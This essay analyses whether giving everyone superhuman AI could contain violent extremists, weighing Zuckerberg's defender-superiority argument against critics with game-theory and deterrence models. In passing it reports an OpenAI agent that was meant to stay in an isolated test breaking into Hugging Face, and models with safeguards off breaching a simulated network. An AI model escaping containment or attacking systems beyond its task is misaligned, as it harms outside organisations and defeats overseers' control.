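# Could a world in which violent extremists have superhuman AI be stable?

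## What is being asked, and what would count as stable?

A violent extremist group is a non-state organisation that uses or plans violence against people for an ideological, religious or political end. Most such groups have few members and little money, and they seldom have the scientists or engineers that a very large attack would take. Artificial intelligence (AI) could ease some of these limits. Several companies are trying to build systems with superhuman capability, meaning they outperform the best human experts at planning, research, hacking and persuasion. Some people in the industry also want broad access, a policy under which almost anyone may use the most capable AI with few restrictions. Extremist groups would then be among the users.

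Mark Zuckerberg, who signed Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* in August 2026, thinks a balance of power would keep people safe in a world where violent extremists have superhuman AI, because defenders would have it too. David Wroe, a fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, objects in Open Forum's *Balance of terror* that nobody can count on such an equilibrium. He points out that Cold War strategists spent whole careers on keeping two nuclear powers stable, and that this time there would be 8.3 billion players.

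### The scenario

Suppose that every organisation on Earth can use the same superhuman AI. Hospitals, banks, armies, schools, police forces and water companies have it, and so does a group of a few hundred people who want mass death. They believe that the world would be better with nearly everyone dead, themselves included, and they are not seeking territory, a ransom or seats in a parliament.

Most real extremist groups are unlike this one, since they want things that a ruined world could not give them. The extreme case still matters, because a policy of access for everyone cannot exclude such a group. Saying that peace would hold as long as no such group existed is a weaker claim than saying that the balance would contain one.

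AI in late 2026 falls short of the scenario, though by less than it did in the spring. In December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described how two OpenAI models with their safeguards off broke into a well-secured simulated company network without human help in every completed run. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, adds that a setup error had started the models further inside the network than the testers intended, and that a real attacker would still have to get in and outpace any security staff. The gap looks wider outside hacking. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on 11 tasks from its own work to see whether they could automate the organisation, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) concluded "not yet" in *The Epoch Brief*. Meanwhile, extremists are using the AI that already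 exists. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, describes how the Nigerian group Boko Haram has built ordinary AI into its operations.

### What "unlimited capability" can mean

People who worry about this scenario sometimes speak of extremists with unlimited capability. This can mean unlimited expert advice, unlimited autonomous digital work, or unlimited means to act in the physical world, and the danger differs considerably among the three. Dario Amodei's definition of "powerful AI" in *The Adolescence of Technology* helps distinguish these meanings. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and has no body of its own.

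In the first case, the AI only gives advice. A member of the group can ask it anything and get a better answer than the best specialist would give, with patient help whenever something goes wrong. People still have to do everything themselves, but they no longer need specialist training to do it. Amodei argues that the ability to cause mass death and the wish to do so have tended not to occur in the same person, because someone with the necessary training usually has a career, a disciplined character and a lot to lose. Expert advice for all would weaken that protection, since the group would no longer need to find the rare specialist who shares its aims. Amodei also considers what he regards as the best objection, that most disturbed people lack the patience for a project of many months even with an AI to guide them. He thinks this may well be true of many of them but calls it flimsy protection,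 partly because ideologically committed terrorists have shown plenty of patience.

AI helps a group more with digital work, because it can do the work itself. Amodei's powerful AI can carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own, such as writing software, running experiments by remote control, ordering goods and directing people. He imagines millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The group's size then matters much less, since twenty people could have the output of a large agency if they could pay for the computing. Hacking and persuasion are almost entirely digital work, so in these areas having access to a model comes closest to having the capability itself.

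An AI model does not come with physical means such as factories, laboratories, vehicles and raw materials. A powerful AI could control existing machines and perhaps design new ones, but somebody would still have to own those machines or take them over. A group with unlimited physical means would already be something like a great power. This is the most frightening version of the scenario, and the one that follows least directly from handing out software.

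None of the three can be unlimited for everyone. Even Meta, which wants to deliver superintelligence to billions of people, expects the supply of computing power to remain finite and plans to auction the extra capacity. Materials are scarce because any that one organisation holds are unavailable to others. Time is scarce too. An AI may think a hundred times faster than a person, but deliveries, construction and biological experiments still take about as long as before. Amodei lists the response time of the physical world among the limits on the powerful AI he describes.

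Giving everyone unlimited abilities would also be contradictory. If one organisation could break into any computer and another could keep out any intruder, there would be no consistent answer to what happens when the first attacks the second. "The same AI for everyone" therefore has to mean that everyone's AI is equally skilled, while their other resources differ. The group in the scenario has an AI that gives excellent advice and works without tiring, but how many copies it can run and what it can obtain depend on its money and on who is trying to stop it.

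### Three tests of stability

Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, studied how stability depends on the number of independent powers. They defined the stability of the international system as a whole as the probability that it keeps its essential characteristics, that no single nation becomes dominant, that most members survive, and that no large-scale war occurs. This definition is useful because it makes stability a matter of degree. But it concerns nations, and it tolerates the loss of a few members, which is too weak a standard if one attack could kill most people everywhere.

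For a world that includes the group in the scenario, stability comes down to three tests:

1. Nobody gains by departing from peace. Given what all the others are doing, no actor would do better by attacking. Game theorists call such a state a Nash equilibrium.
2. Small shocks die out. A rumour, a local attack or a sudden technical advance on one side leads to responses that calm things down. A marble at the bottom of a bowl rolls back after a push. A marble balanced on top of an upturned bowl is also at rest, and a touch sends it off.
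3. Single errors are survivable. A false alarm, a misread order or an AI agent that does something its owner never intended may cost a great deal, but the world is still there afterwards.

A world can pass one of these and fail another, and a very small game is enough to see how.

### Two actors, then three

Suppose two actors, A and B, each have a button that destroys everything, and each values survival at 100 and destruction at 0. If both hold back, both get 100. If either presses, both get 0. Neither has a reason to press, so mutual restraint passes the first test.

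It passes the second as well, at least in this form. Suppose A begins to fear that B will press, with probability *p*. Holding back is now worth 100 × (1 − *p*) to A, while pressing is still worth 0, so A holds back unless it is certain that B will press. This result depends largely on there being no reward for pressing first. Suppose instead that whoever presses first survives in a shelter, with a life worth 60. Restraint is still an equilibrium if neither actor fears the other, because 100 is more than 60. But A will now press if 100 × (1 − *p*) is less than 60, which happens when *p* is above 0.4. B can work this out too, which gives B more reason to fear A and to press first. Small scares still die out, but a large enough one leads someone to press and end the world. If life in the shelter were worth 95, a fear of just over 5 percent would be enough to make A press.

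The next case again has no shelter, but it adds a third actor, C, who has the same button. C's wishes are the opposite of the others', with destruction valued at 100 and survival at 0.

| Outcome | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody presses | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Anybody presses | 0 | 0 | 100 |

If all three hold back, C can raise its payoff from 0 to 100 by pressing, so restraint is no longer an equilibrium. A cannot deter C, because the worst thing A could threaten is what C wants. A and B have not changed, but a single actor like C is enough to break the equilibrium, even if a million more actors love life as much as A and B do. The only remedies lie outside the game. A and B would have to keep C from getting a working button or make sure the button fails.

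The game is crude in ways that favour C. Real attacks often fail, defenders act to stop them, and no known device destroys everything at the press of a button. The game still supports the limited point that a wish to stay alive, however widely shared, does not by itself restrain someone who lacks it. An argument that broad access is stable needs something more, and the likely candidates are good defences and C's lack of means.

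The third test is harder to pass, even without C. If A and B each have a 1 percent chance per year of pressing the button by mistake, the chance that both get through a given year without an accident is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 percent. Over fifty years it falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so destruction within half a century is more likely than not, even though neither actor ever wanted it. The first test is met right up to the accident, because neither would have gained by pressing on purpose in any of those years. A less destructive button would have helped, but better intentions would not, because A and B already had the best possible ones.

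A state might pass all three tests and still be very hard to reach. In Open Forum, Wroe warns that a period of cyberattacks and other damage could come before any equilibrium and be bad enough to prevent us from reaching it. In the terms of the game, C may get its button before A and B have built anything that would make the button fail.

### Stable does not mean good

In another variation, C wants to live and demands 30 out of every 100 from A and from B. If A and B believe that C will press the button unless they pay, each expects to keep 70 by paying and nothing by refusing. They therefore pay, and nobody gains by stopping. This arrangement could last for generations, but only while A and B believe the threat. A C that values life would lose by carrying it out, so A and B might doubt it and refuse to pay. The same threat is more believable from a group known to embrace martyrdom, so extremists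 may be better placed for blackmail than people who are merely greedy.

Tyranny can be stable in the same way. Amodei worries less about terrorists than about a government using a monopoly on powerful AI to set up a worldwide totalitarian dictatorship. Autocracies today need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Autonomous weapons and AI surveillance would remove that check. Such a regime might pass all three tests, since rebels would gain nothing by rising, unrest would die out quickly, and the regime could survive its own mistakes because its subjects would bear the harm. Deutsch and Singer would not call this stable, because their definition excludes systems that a single nation dominates. Under the three tests, though, whether a stable world is worth having is a separate question, for restricted access as much as for broad access.

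### Three ideas from the study of war

Deterrence means preventing an attack by changing what the attacker expects from it. Deterrence by punishment threatens a consequence that the attacker wants to avoid. It requires attribution, which means identifying the attacker confidently enough to respond. Deterrence by denial makes the attack unlikely to succeed. Threats of punishment can't deter the C who longs for destruction, but denial might, if C would rather wait than waste its one chance.

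The offence-defence balance is how much attackers gain, compared with defenders, from a given amount of resources or technology. The idea goes back to the political scientist Robert Jervis in 1978. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) explains that a technology that helps defence more than offence gives both sides less incentive to attack, so in theory the balance measures stability. On land, a rule of thumb is that an invader needs three times the defender's force. In computer networks, many people think the attacker has the advantage, but there is no consensus. Lohn doubts that a single balance can be defined, since the term may refer to money spent, damage done, room for coercion or inconvenience. He prefers to ask whether AI shifts the advantage towards attackers or defenders. The idea was also developed for rival states, which consider what they could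 lose by attacking. If a group wants destruction for its own sake, strong defences may make its attacks less likely to succeed without reducing its desire to attack.

A balance of power is a distribution of strength in which rivals check each other, so that none can dominate. Deutsch and Singer gave the concept a central place in the classical literature of diplomatic history. *The Balance of Power* (1989) formally models systems of any number of countries and concludes that both the system and its members' resources can be stable. This result applies to countries, which have territory and a population to lose. Zuckerberg's proposal extends the idea to individuals and organisations of every kind, including some that have neither.

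## Why might access for everyone keep extremists in check?

Zuckerberg's argument starts from a fear of monopoly. He made it in *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (Zuckerberg, 2026), which the Wall Street Journal published on 28 July, and at greater length in an essay that appeared on Meta's website on 10 August. In the article he warns that a handful of institutions with superintelligence, his word for AI beyond human capacity, would gain a controlling influence over economics, science and politics even if they meant well. He told the journalist Mike Allen, in Axios' *Zuckerberg*, that centralisation worries him more than any of the specific risks other people talk about. He proposes giving the technology to everyone, which he thinks would also keep dangerous people in check.

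### The superintelligent lawyer

Both texts contain the same thought experiment. If only one person has a superintelligent lawyer, that person can win in court even when in the wrong, so justice gets worse. If everyone has one, the unfair advantage disappears, and Zuckerberg expects justice to be fairer and quicker than it is today, when one side often has more skill and money than the other.

The last step depends on something particular to courts, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a judge gives the side that is in the right twice as much credit for the same quality of argument. With equally good lawyers, that side wins two cases in three. If the side in the wrong hires a lawyer ten times as good, the odds become 2 to 10, and the side in the right wins one case in six. If both sides hire lawyers that good, the odds are 20 to 10, and the side in the right again wins two cases in three.

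Jeremy Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, objects that giving both sides AI makes a lawsuit more expensive without changing who wins, and that AI could overwhelm the courts with motions. That seems right for opponents who were already well matched, since their odds stay the same. But access would change the result for people who could hardly afford a lawyer before, and they are the people Zuckerberg has in mind.

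The analogy is weaker outside the courtroom. Equal skill favoured the right side only because a judge gave that side extra credit. There is no judge between an extremist group and a hospital, so by the same arithmetic equal skill gives each side an even chance. The hospital would need twice the attacker's strength to have a two-in-three chance of winning.

A court also has police to enforce its rulings. A litigant who loses must pay or go to prison, and the court keeps operating. However good the lawyers are, neither side can win by destroying the court and everyone in it. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future* makes the related point that people have to design checks and balances, with constitutions, due process and enforceable rights. Rival interests left alone sometimes reach an equilibrium and sometimes start an arms race.

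A defender of broad access has two decent answers. First, Zuckerberg uses the lawyer example mainly to show why monopoly is unfair, and it does show that. Second, judges, police and armies would still exist, and they would have AI too. The second answer matters more for extremism, but it changes the argument. In that case, a public authority would restrain violent people by being stronger than they are, and it is less clear what giving everyone else the same AI adds.

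### The superhuman hacker

Another thought experiment in the essay is about cybersecurity. If only one person had superhuman hacking skill, they could break into almost any system. If everyone had it, system owners could find and fix the weaknesses themselves, and Zuckerberg expects that all systems would end up more secure than they are now.

Zuckerberg explained the mechanism more fully in his April 2024 podcast interview with Patel, *Mark Zuckerberg*. Someone who travelled back a year or two, knowing all the security holes discovered since, could get into nearly any system. He thinks a very intelligent AI would be like that traveller. One way society has dealt with security holes so far is open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change. Many people look for the holes, and a single repair can spread to banks, hospitals and governments. If everyone has the same AI, nobody has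 the traveller's advantage over everyone else.

This example fits extremism better than the courtroom example does, because the protection doesn't require a judge. Once a hospital has fixed a security flaw, an intruder can't use it, whatever the intruder believes or wants. Zuckerberg expects the advantage to become decisive when most of the world's code is verifiably secure. "Verifiably secure" usually means that someone can prove mathematically that a program does only what it should.

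Zuckerberg also cites a break-in this summer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a case where the victim relied on widely available open models to patch vulnerabilities. The attacker was an internal OpenAI agent that was supposed to be in an isolated test, according to Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*. The example supports his argument because the threat came from inside a leading company and the repair used tools open to all. It is weaker evidence about a fight in which both sides have the same model and one wants to do lasting damage.

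Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future called Zuckerberg out of touch but agreed with him about open-source AI, as Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. Lane thinks shared access matters for protection when AI can hack voting systems and the computers that pay out benefits.

Even with access to an AI, somebody at the water company has to run the AI, then test and install the repair. Zuckerberg allows for this, and wants AI companies to commit engineers to securing critical infrastructure and to give the government checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. This is a form of defender-first access, in which those who protect systems and people get a new capability before the public does. He accepts that the government may need a head start, but he doesn't want it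 to delay public release by much.

### The argument as five premises

Neither text sets the argument out formally. Put together in its strongest form, it goes roughly like this:

1. Capability is widely shared. Almost anyone can use AI of similar quality, free or at a low price.
2. Most users are not destructive.
3. Defenders have more computing power than attackers, and sometimes better models.
4. Those resources buy protection.
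5. Concentrating the capability in a few hands would be worse.

The first four arguments are meant to show that broad access would contain extremists. The fifth is a fallback. Even if some attacks got through, broad access could still be the better policy, provided the alternative was more dangerous.

Zuckerberg leaves the second premise mostly unstated. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, stated it openly in 2024 when he told the podcaster Fridman, in *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, that people are fundamentally good. Even if that is true of nearly everyone, the exceptions could be numerous. If one person in 100,000 wanted mass death, there would be about 83,000 such people in the world. The peaceful majority would not stop them unless it turned its greater resources into protection. The second premise therefore helps only if the third and fourth hold.

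The third premise is plausible for rich countries. In a 2024 statement quoted by TIME, Zuckerberg argued that as long as everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and institutions with more computing power can check bad actors with less. Meta's plan to auction extra computing power would favour these defenders, because states and banks are usually wealthier than extremist groups. Daly complains that the auction would give more computing power to the wealthy, which is a fair complaint about equality.

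Access for everyone would not favour all defenders. A well-funded group might outspend a rural clinic or a poor country. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told TIME that AI-powered attacks are a much greater danger to countries with young institutions and few resources. He also pointed out that large actors are not always benevolent. Trajano and Luyt, writing for the Lowy Institute, describe wide gaps in connectivity, digital skills and infrastructure across Southeast Asia. Defenders are separate organisations with separate budgets, so a lead in Washington may do little for a hospital elsewhere.

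The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which the essay supports least. Zuckerberg treats greater resources as protection, but Daly replies that attackers choose when and what to attack, while defenders have to protect everything.

On the fifth premise, Zuckerberg mostly compares broad access with a world in which a few institutions hold superintelligence. Daly calls this a false choice. Governments could regulate the riskiest uses, require independent audits or make companies liable for harm, and none of these would put a single AI in charge of humanity. Zuckerberg answers that restrictions lead towards centralisation even when nobody intends it, and he would allow them only where they are truly necessary. But showing that monopoly is bad doesn't show that restrictions lead to it. The premise is a strong argument against monopoly but a much weaker one against moderate regulation.

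### Superiority rather than balance

By "balance of power", Zuckerberg means one that favors defenders over extremists, which both supporters and critics can misunderstand. He writes that people in a free society have tools they can use for good or harm, but the police and the military have more weapons and more intelligence. He expects defenders to get more out of the same AI models because they can run them on more computers. Whatever the threat, he writes, the defenders "must always have a greater balance of power and resources".

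A balance of power usually means that no one can dominate. Zuckerberg uses the phrase this way in his essay when he writes about citizens, companies and governments checking one another. When he turns to terrorists and criminals, he means that they should always be weaker, so his argument requires one side to dominate the other.

His argument applies only if extremists have fewer resources than the states opposing them. It gives no reason to expect safety if a group somehow matched those states, and he does not claim that extremists with unlimited capability would be harmless. He also supports safeguards on release and use. He wants AI companies to help the police identify people who misuse their systems, and he says that Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models.

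Another part of the essay makes the superiority that defenders need look less secure. Zuckerberg says self-improving AI could in theory get a hundred or more times as much intelligence from the same electricity. Its owner might then overpower everyone else with a fraction of the world's computers. He is worried about a leading company or an AI gaining this advantage, but the same arithmetic applies to anyone. Defenders with a hundred times as much computing power would lose their whole lead if the other side alone found a hundredfold improvement.

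A defender of broad access could reply that large organisations are more likely to find such improvements, and that rivals copy innovations within months, as Zuckerberg says. An extremist group would then need unusual luck to get ahead and stay ahead. This is a reasonable reply about who is likely to lead, but a few months could be long enough for an attack.

Two of his promises are also in tension. He wants companies to help identify bad actors, but he also wants a fully private mode in which even Meta cannot see, and therefore cannot report, what people do with their agents. A company could still notice things outside the private mode, such as payments or unusual amounts of computing, but the more private the service is, the more the police would have to find out by other means.

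### The biological exception

Zuckerberg lists bioterrorism under the same general pattern as hacking, but adds cautions that he does not apply to hacking. He says the subject calls for "additional humility" because there are few precedents to show how likely an attack is. He observes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades, but that this has rarely become a significant problem. He suggests this may be because such attacks are less profitable than cyberattacks.

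That explanation doesn't fit violent extremists well, because by definition they want something other than money. If a lack of profit were the only obstacle, they would already have had reason to act. They are more likely held back by the lack of skill that Amodei describes, which expert AI could reduce.

His proposals rely mostly on physical obstacles. He argues that governments should limit the production and distribution of harmful materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling the spread of knowledge, and speed up the development and approval of cures and vaccines. He also thinks AI companies should keep working to reduce biological and chemical risks in their models, and that society should adjust its strategy if harmful examples begin to emerge.

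The first two measures are forms of denial and would help whether or not everyone had superhuman AI. Broad access may contribute to the cures, since more people could do research, but the control of materials does not come from users checking one another.

Critics object most to the idea of adjusting later. Daly calls it a terrible standard for rare but catastrophic events. Casey Newton complains in Platformer that Zuckerberg never explains how his framework would handle a harm "we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic. Zuckerberg does propose some action in the meantime, and holding back research also does harm if it delays a cure. But learning from harmful examples works when the first ones are small, and a group planning a single enormous attack may not carry out a small one first.

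### Wroe's reply

Replying to the newspaper article in Open Forum, David Wroe compares the case for broad access to the American slogan that only a good guy with a gun stops a bad guy with a gun. He calls the slogan an ideological principle rather than an evidence-based way to reduce harm, and points to gun deaths. He then asks readers to imagine giving all 8.3 billion people on Earth very big guns.

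Wroe's comparison of AI to a gun works where AI resembles a weapon. The ability to hack other people would not protect a hospital's patients, just as a gun does not make a victim bulletproof. But the hospital can also use the same AI to repair its own software, which is more like armour, so the comparison is more persuasive for attacks that have no quick fix. Wroe grants that AI is more than a weapon and might help solve some of humanity's greatest problems.

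His contrast between the two players of the Cold War and 8.3 billion players needs some adjustment too. Two players have one relationship to keep stable, while *n* players have *n*(*n* − 1)/2, which for 8.3 billion people is about 34 billion billion. A defender of broad access can fairly answer that hardly any of these pairs matter, because most people don't want to attack each other and live under governments that would punish them if they did. The contest that matters is between a much smaller number of violent groups and the institutions that oppose them. Even so, more players mean more chances that one of them is like C in the three-player game.

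Wroe's strongest argument is that Zuckerberg exempted biological threats. If the most dangerous use needs an exception, Wroe argues, the strategy cannot be very reliable for more immediate risks such as hacking. Zuckerberg does make this exception in his article. He writes that full access for everyone will be the best protection "in most cases, like cybersecurity", but for other risks, including biological ones, he recommends that governments and other institutions coordinate more on deploying capable models responsibly.

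Wroe's description fits the essay less well. "Exempted" would be too strong a word, because the essay applies its general rule that defenders must be stronger to biology too, and adds extra precautions. Wroe's conclusion is also open to challenge. A company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, but nobody can do that with a vaccine, and this difference could justify different policies for software and biology. An exception for biology therefore does not show that the strategy fails for hacking. But biology may matter most when the concern is extremists who want mass death, and Zuckerberg himself does not rely on access alone there.

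Wroe favours regulation by accountable, elected governments, and cautious deployment that lets defenders keep pace with attackers at each step. He does not want governments to have unlimited AI while everyone else goes without. He and Zuckerberg both want defenders to be ready, so they are closer on this point than the gun comparison suggests, but they disagree about how long the public should wait.

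### How the argument has changed since 2023

In December 2023, LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, argued that terrorists would not have the means to take over the world with open-source AI. They would need money, talent and 2,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, in a place where nobody could detect them, according to Business Insider's *Meta's chief AI scientist says terrorists and rogue states aren't going to ...* (2023). His point about hardware is less relevant to smaller harms. Muse Glimmer, an open model that Meta released on the day of Zuckerberg's essay, can run on a personal computer, according to Chan and Ortutay.

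Within weeks LeCun made a different argument. In January 2024 the journalist Perrigo asked him what would happen if someone built an urge to dominate into an AI. LeCun answered that it would be "my good AI against your bad AI", with smarter, good systems taking down the bad ones, much as police and armies do. Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which they would lack in a world of open-source AI. LeCun replied that many Americans have access to extremely powerful weapons although the police keep the legal monopoly. This was two years before Wroe used guns to argue for the other side.

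Zuckerberg was more tentative in the April 2024 interview. He told Patel that someone with a weaker AI would have less success against a system protected by a stronger one. When Patel asked whether this applied to bioweapons, Zuckerberg said he did not know that it applied to everything, and agreed that the worry made sense. He also said Meta would stop releasing models openly if their capabilities changed in a way that made release irresponsible.

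By July 2025 Zuckerberg was warning that Meta would have to be careful about what it released (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*). Over the following year the company prioritized models it could keep to itself and charge for, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg's 6500-word vision*. The 2026 essay marks a partial return to open releases. It also makes the old prediction that better AI would win conditional on society making sure that the defenders stay ahead.

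LeCun, who has since left Meta, has changed his position less. In a 2026 speech at the United Nations, which Belshaw (2026) transcribes in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, he called the dangers of misuse very widely overstated and compared limits on access to limits on the printing press in the 15th century. The comparison is harder to apply to an AI that can carry out the hacking itself than to one that answers questions, because books give readers information but don't act for them.

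## Could extremist groups be deterred?

Zuckerberg's argument depends on defenders being stronger than the extremists. If AI let a small group do as much damage as a great power, that strength would matter much less, and peace would have to depend on something else. Strategists have studied a similar situation since the 1950s, and some concluded that nobody dares to attack first when everyone can do terrible harm to everyone else.

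### Peace through mutual vulnerability

The best-known version of this argument is in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), in which Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international politics, claimed that the world would be safer if more countries slowly acquired the bomb. He argued that nuclear weapons make leaders more careful because they have to worry about whether their country will survive a war, not just whether it will win. Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War in the 1850s with vague plans because they expected an easy victory over Russia, whereas Kennedy and Khrushchev took great care in the Cuban missile crisis because they might have lost everything.

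Waltz thinks even an uncertain threat of retaliation is enough to deter an attack. If an attacker would gain 5 from attacking but lose 100 if the victim retaliated, it should expect a net loss whenever the chance of retaliation is above 5 percent. A poor country might therefore deter attacks with ten real weapons and ten dummies, as long as its enemies believed that some of the real ones would survive.

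The political scientist Morton Kaplan described an extreme case of mutual vulnerability in his 1957 book *System and Process in International Politics*. One of the book's six types of international system, listed in New World Encyclopedia's *Morton Kaplan*, is the "unit veto" system, in which every actor can destroy every other. Size gives no protection there, so each actor's safety depends on the restraint of all the others. The economist Kenneth Boulding, in his review *Theoretical systems and political realities*, valued the book more for the line of inquiry it opened than for its conclusions.

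*A Multi-Bloc Model of The International System* points out that Kaplan's actors were nation-states. Extending his model to groups of twenty people is risky because Waltz's confidence depends heavily on what states are like. Waltz observes that rulers want a country they can continue to rule. Even Idi Amin and Muammar Gaddafi became cautious when foreign retaliation might have removed them from power, but an extremist group may have no country to lose.

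The difficulty of building a nuclear bomb also keeps it from many of the people who might misuse it. Waltz notes that a nuclear programme takes years of steady work by administrators and scientists, which unstable governments find hard to sustain. Using an AI model that anyone can download requires no such effort. Waltz also points out that a leader cannot wage war alone. Early in 1945, Hitler apparently ordered his forces to begin gas warfare, and nobody carried out the order. A leader with AI agents might depend on far fewer people who could refuse.

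Waltz thought the gradual spread of nuclear weapons was better than either no spread or rapid spread. The number of nuclear powers had grown to only seven in 35 years, and he called this slowness fortunate because it gave states time to learn to live with the weapons. AI companies copy each other's advances within months, so his argument overall counts more against sudden, broad access to AI than for it.

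### When the victim cannot hit back

Three centuries earlier, the philosopher Thomas Hobbes had drawn the opposite conclusion from an equal power to kill. He argued in *Leviathan* that people are roughly equal because the weakest can kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining with others. In his account, this equality makes people fear one another and gives each a reason to act first. The result is a "war of every man against every man". Hobbes thought there could be no law or justice without a common power to enforce it.

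Waltz and Hobbes both imagine actors with no ruler above them, yet Waltz expects peace and Hobbes expects war. Much of the difference depends on whether the victim can retaliate. A man murdered in his sleep cannot take revenge, so his enemy gains by striking first, whereas a country with hidden missiles can still retaliate after losing its cities. Waltz requires that part of a deterrent force be able to survive an attack without having to be fired early in response to what may be a false alarm, and that the force be safe from accidents and unauthorised use.

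With superhuman AI, extremist groups might be much less able than states to retaliate after an attack. A large state could probably still retaliate after a cyberattack, although a pandemic might leave it with few people to respond and no clear idea of whom to blame. A small group could lose all its members in one police raid. Unless it had set up an automatic response, it would be as vulnerable as Hobbes's sleeping man and would have good reason to strike before anyone found it.

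The political scientist Scott Sagan has a different objection, which would apply even if every leader wanted peace. In Waltz and Sagan's *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a book-length debate, Waltz argues that "more may be better" and Sagan that "more will be worse". Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) gives Sagan's reasons as accidents, miscalculation and the biases of the organisations that handle the weapons. It calls the debate unfair because Sagan has to be right only once.

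Waltz replies that new nuclear states have every incentive to look after their weapons, and that every country so far has managed to control them. But an actor can have that incentive and still lack the competence to prevent accidents. The two actors in the earlier game also had every incentive to avoid pressing their buttons by mistake. A group in hiding would have even more trouble than a poor country, because it can't rehearse openly or invite outside inspectors, and a faction that leaves after a quarrel can take a copy of the AI with it. AI agents might make fewer mistakes than exhausted officers, but they can also do things nobody ordered, as OpenAI's agent did at Hugging Face.

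### The condition for deterrence by punishment

Suppose that a group gains *B* from an attack. The chance that someone identifies and punishes it is *q*, and the punishment would cost it *C*. The expected cost is *q* × *C*, so the group attacks if

*B* > *qC*.

With *B* = 3 and *C* = 10, the threat deters the group only if *q* is above 0.3. AI could lower *q* by helping a group cover its tracks, or raise it by helping investigators search far more records and spot connections that people would miss. The table compares these possibilities using invented numbers, with *B* kept at 3.

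| Situation | *q* | *C* | Expected cost *qC* | Does the group attack? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | No |
| AI mainly helps the group hide | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | Yes |
| AI mainly helps investigators | 0.8 | 10 | 8 | No |
| The group is indifferent to punishment | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| The group welcomes punishment as martyrdom | 0.8 | −5 | −4 | Yes |

In the last row, the group gains 3 from the attack and expects another 4 from the punishment, so better detective work, which raises *q*, increases its reward for attacking.

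Under this formula, better defences also make it easier to deter the group through punishment. Suppose *B* is 3 because the group values a successful attack at 10 and has a 30 percent chance of success. If better defences cut that chance to 15 percent, *B* falls to 1.5, and a *q* above 0.15 is enough to deter the group. If AI instead doubles the chance of success, *B* rises to 6 and *q* has to be above 0.6. A police force could then catch as many attackers as before and no longer deter the group.

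### Finding the attacker

Investigators usually identify who was behind a high-casualty terrorist attack. *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (Lieber and Press, 2013) found an attribution rate of 97 percent for attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally. For high-casualty attacks worldwide, the rate was 73 percent, according to their *International Security* policy brief, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*. Governments put more effort into finding the culprits when more people die. Most of the successes came from phone intercepts, computer surveillance, informants, ordinary detective work and tips from allies.

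Identification is only part of *q*, because someone also has to punish the attacker. If governments identify 73 percent of attackers and manage to punish half of those, *q* is about 0.37, which is only just enough in the example above. The figures also come from attacks before modern AI, so we can't use them to predict how well a group with a superhuman adviser would hide.

Lieber and Press mainly asked whether a state could use terrorists to deliver a nuclear weapon and escape the blame. A leader who did not fear retaliation could attack directly, so giving the weapon to terrorists makes sense only if it keeps the state anonymous. But a state would trust only an established partner with something so dangerous, and most groups have just one or two sponsors. Among the few countries that sponsored terrorism in 2013, Lieber and Press counted only Pakistan as having nuclear weapons or enough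 material to make one, so investigators would start with a very short list of suspects.

This reasoning has limits even for nuclear weapons, because terrorists might get one without any state deciding to give it to them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of "Nuclear Handoff," But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) makes this objection in its title. Michael Levi, in a report on deterring state sponsors, therefore also considers how to make states guard their weapons and materials better.

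Broad access would weaken the argument much further, because almost everyone on Earth would have the AI and a group would not need a sponsor to get it. Motive, money and physical materials would still narrow the search for the attacker. The list of suspects would probably be longest for attacks carried out entirely by computer, because they require little besides the AI.

Wrongful blame can weaken deterrence too. Waltz suggested that a nuclear-armed Libya would have to be careful even in what it said, because the victim of somebody else's anonymous attack might blame Libya and strike it. But an actor that expects punishment whatever it does has less reason to hold back. Trager and Zagorcheva (2005/06), in *Deterring Terrorism*, emphasise that deterrence needs an offer as well as a threat, so that the other side is better off if it complies.

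The formula can include this. If *r* is the chance that the state will punish the group even when it does nothing, the group attacks if

*B* > (*q* − *r*)*C*.

With *q* at 0.5 and *r* at zero, attacking adds 5 to the group's expected punishment. That is more than the 3 it would gain, so the threat deters it. If *r* is 0.25, attacking adds only 2.5, so the group attacks. A government that cracks down on every suspicious group may therefore weaken its ability to deter attacks, unless the crackdown also takes away the means to carry them out. An AI that produced convincing false evidence could have the same effect without the government intending it.

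### What a group has to lose

*Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition* (Sin, 2024) dates the literature on deterring terrorists to the reaction after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Many analysts at the time, and President George W. Bush's administration, thought deterrence would not work because terrorists seemed irrational, were willing to die, and had no fixed location to retaliate against.

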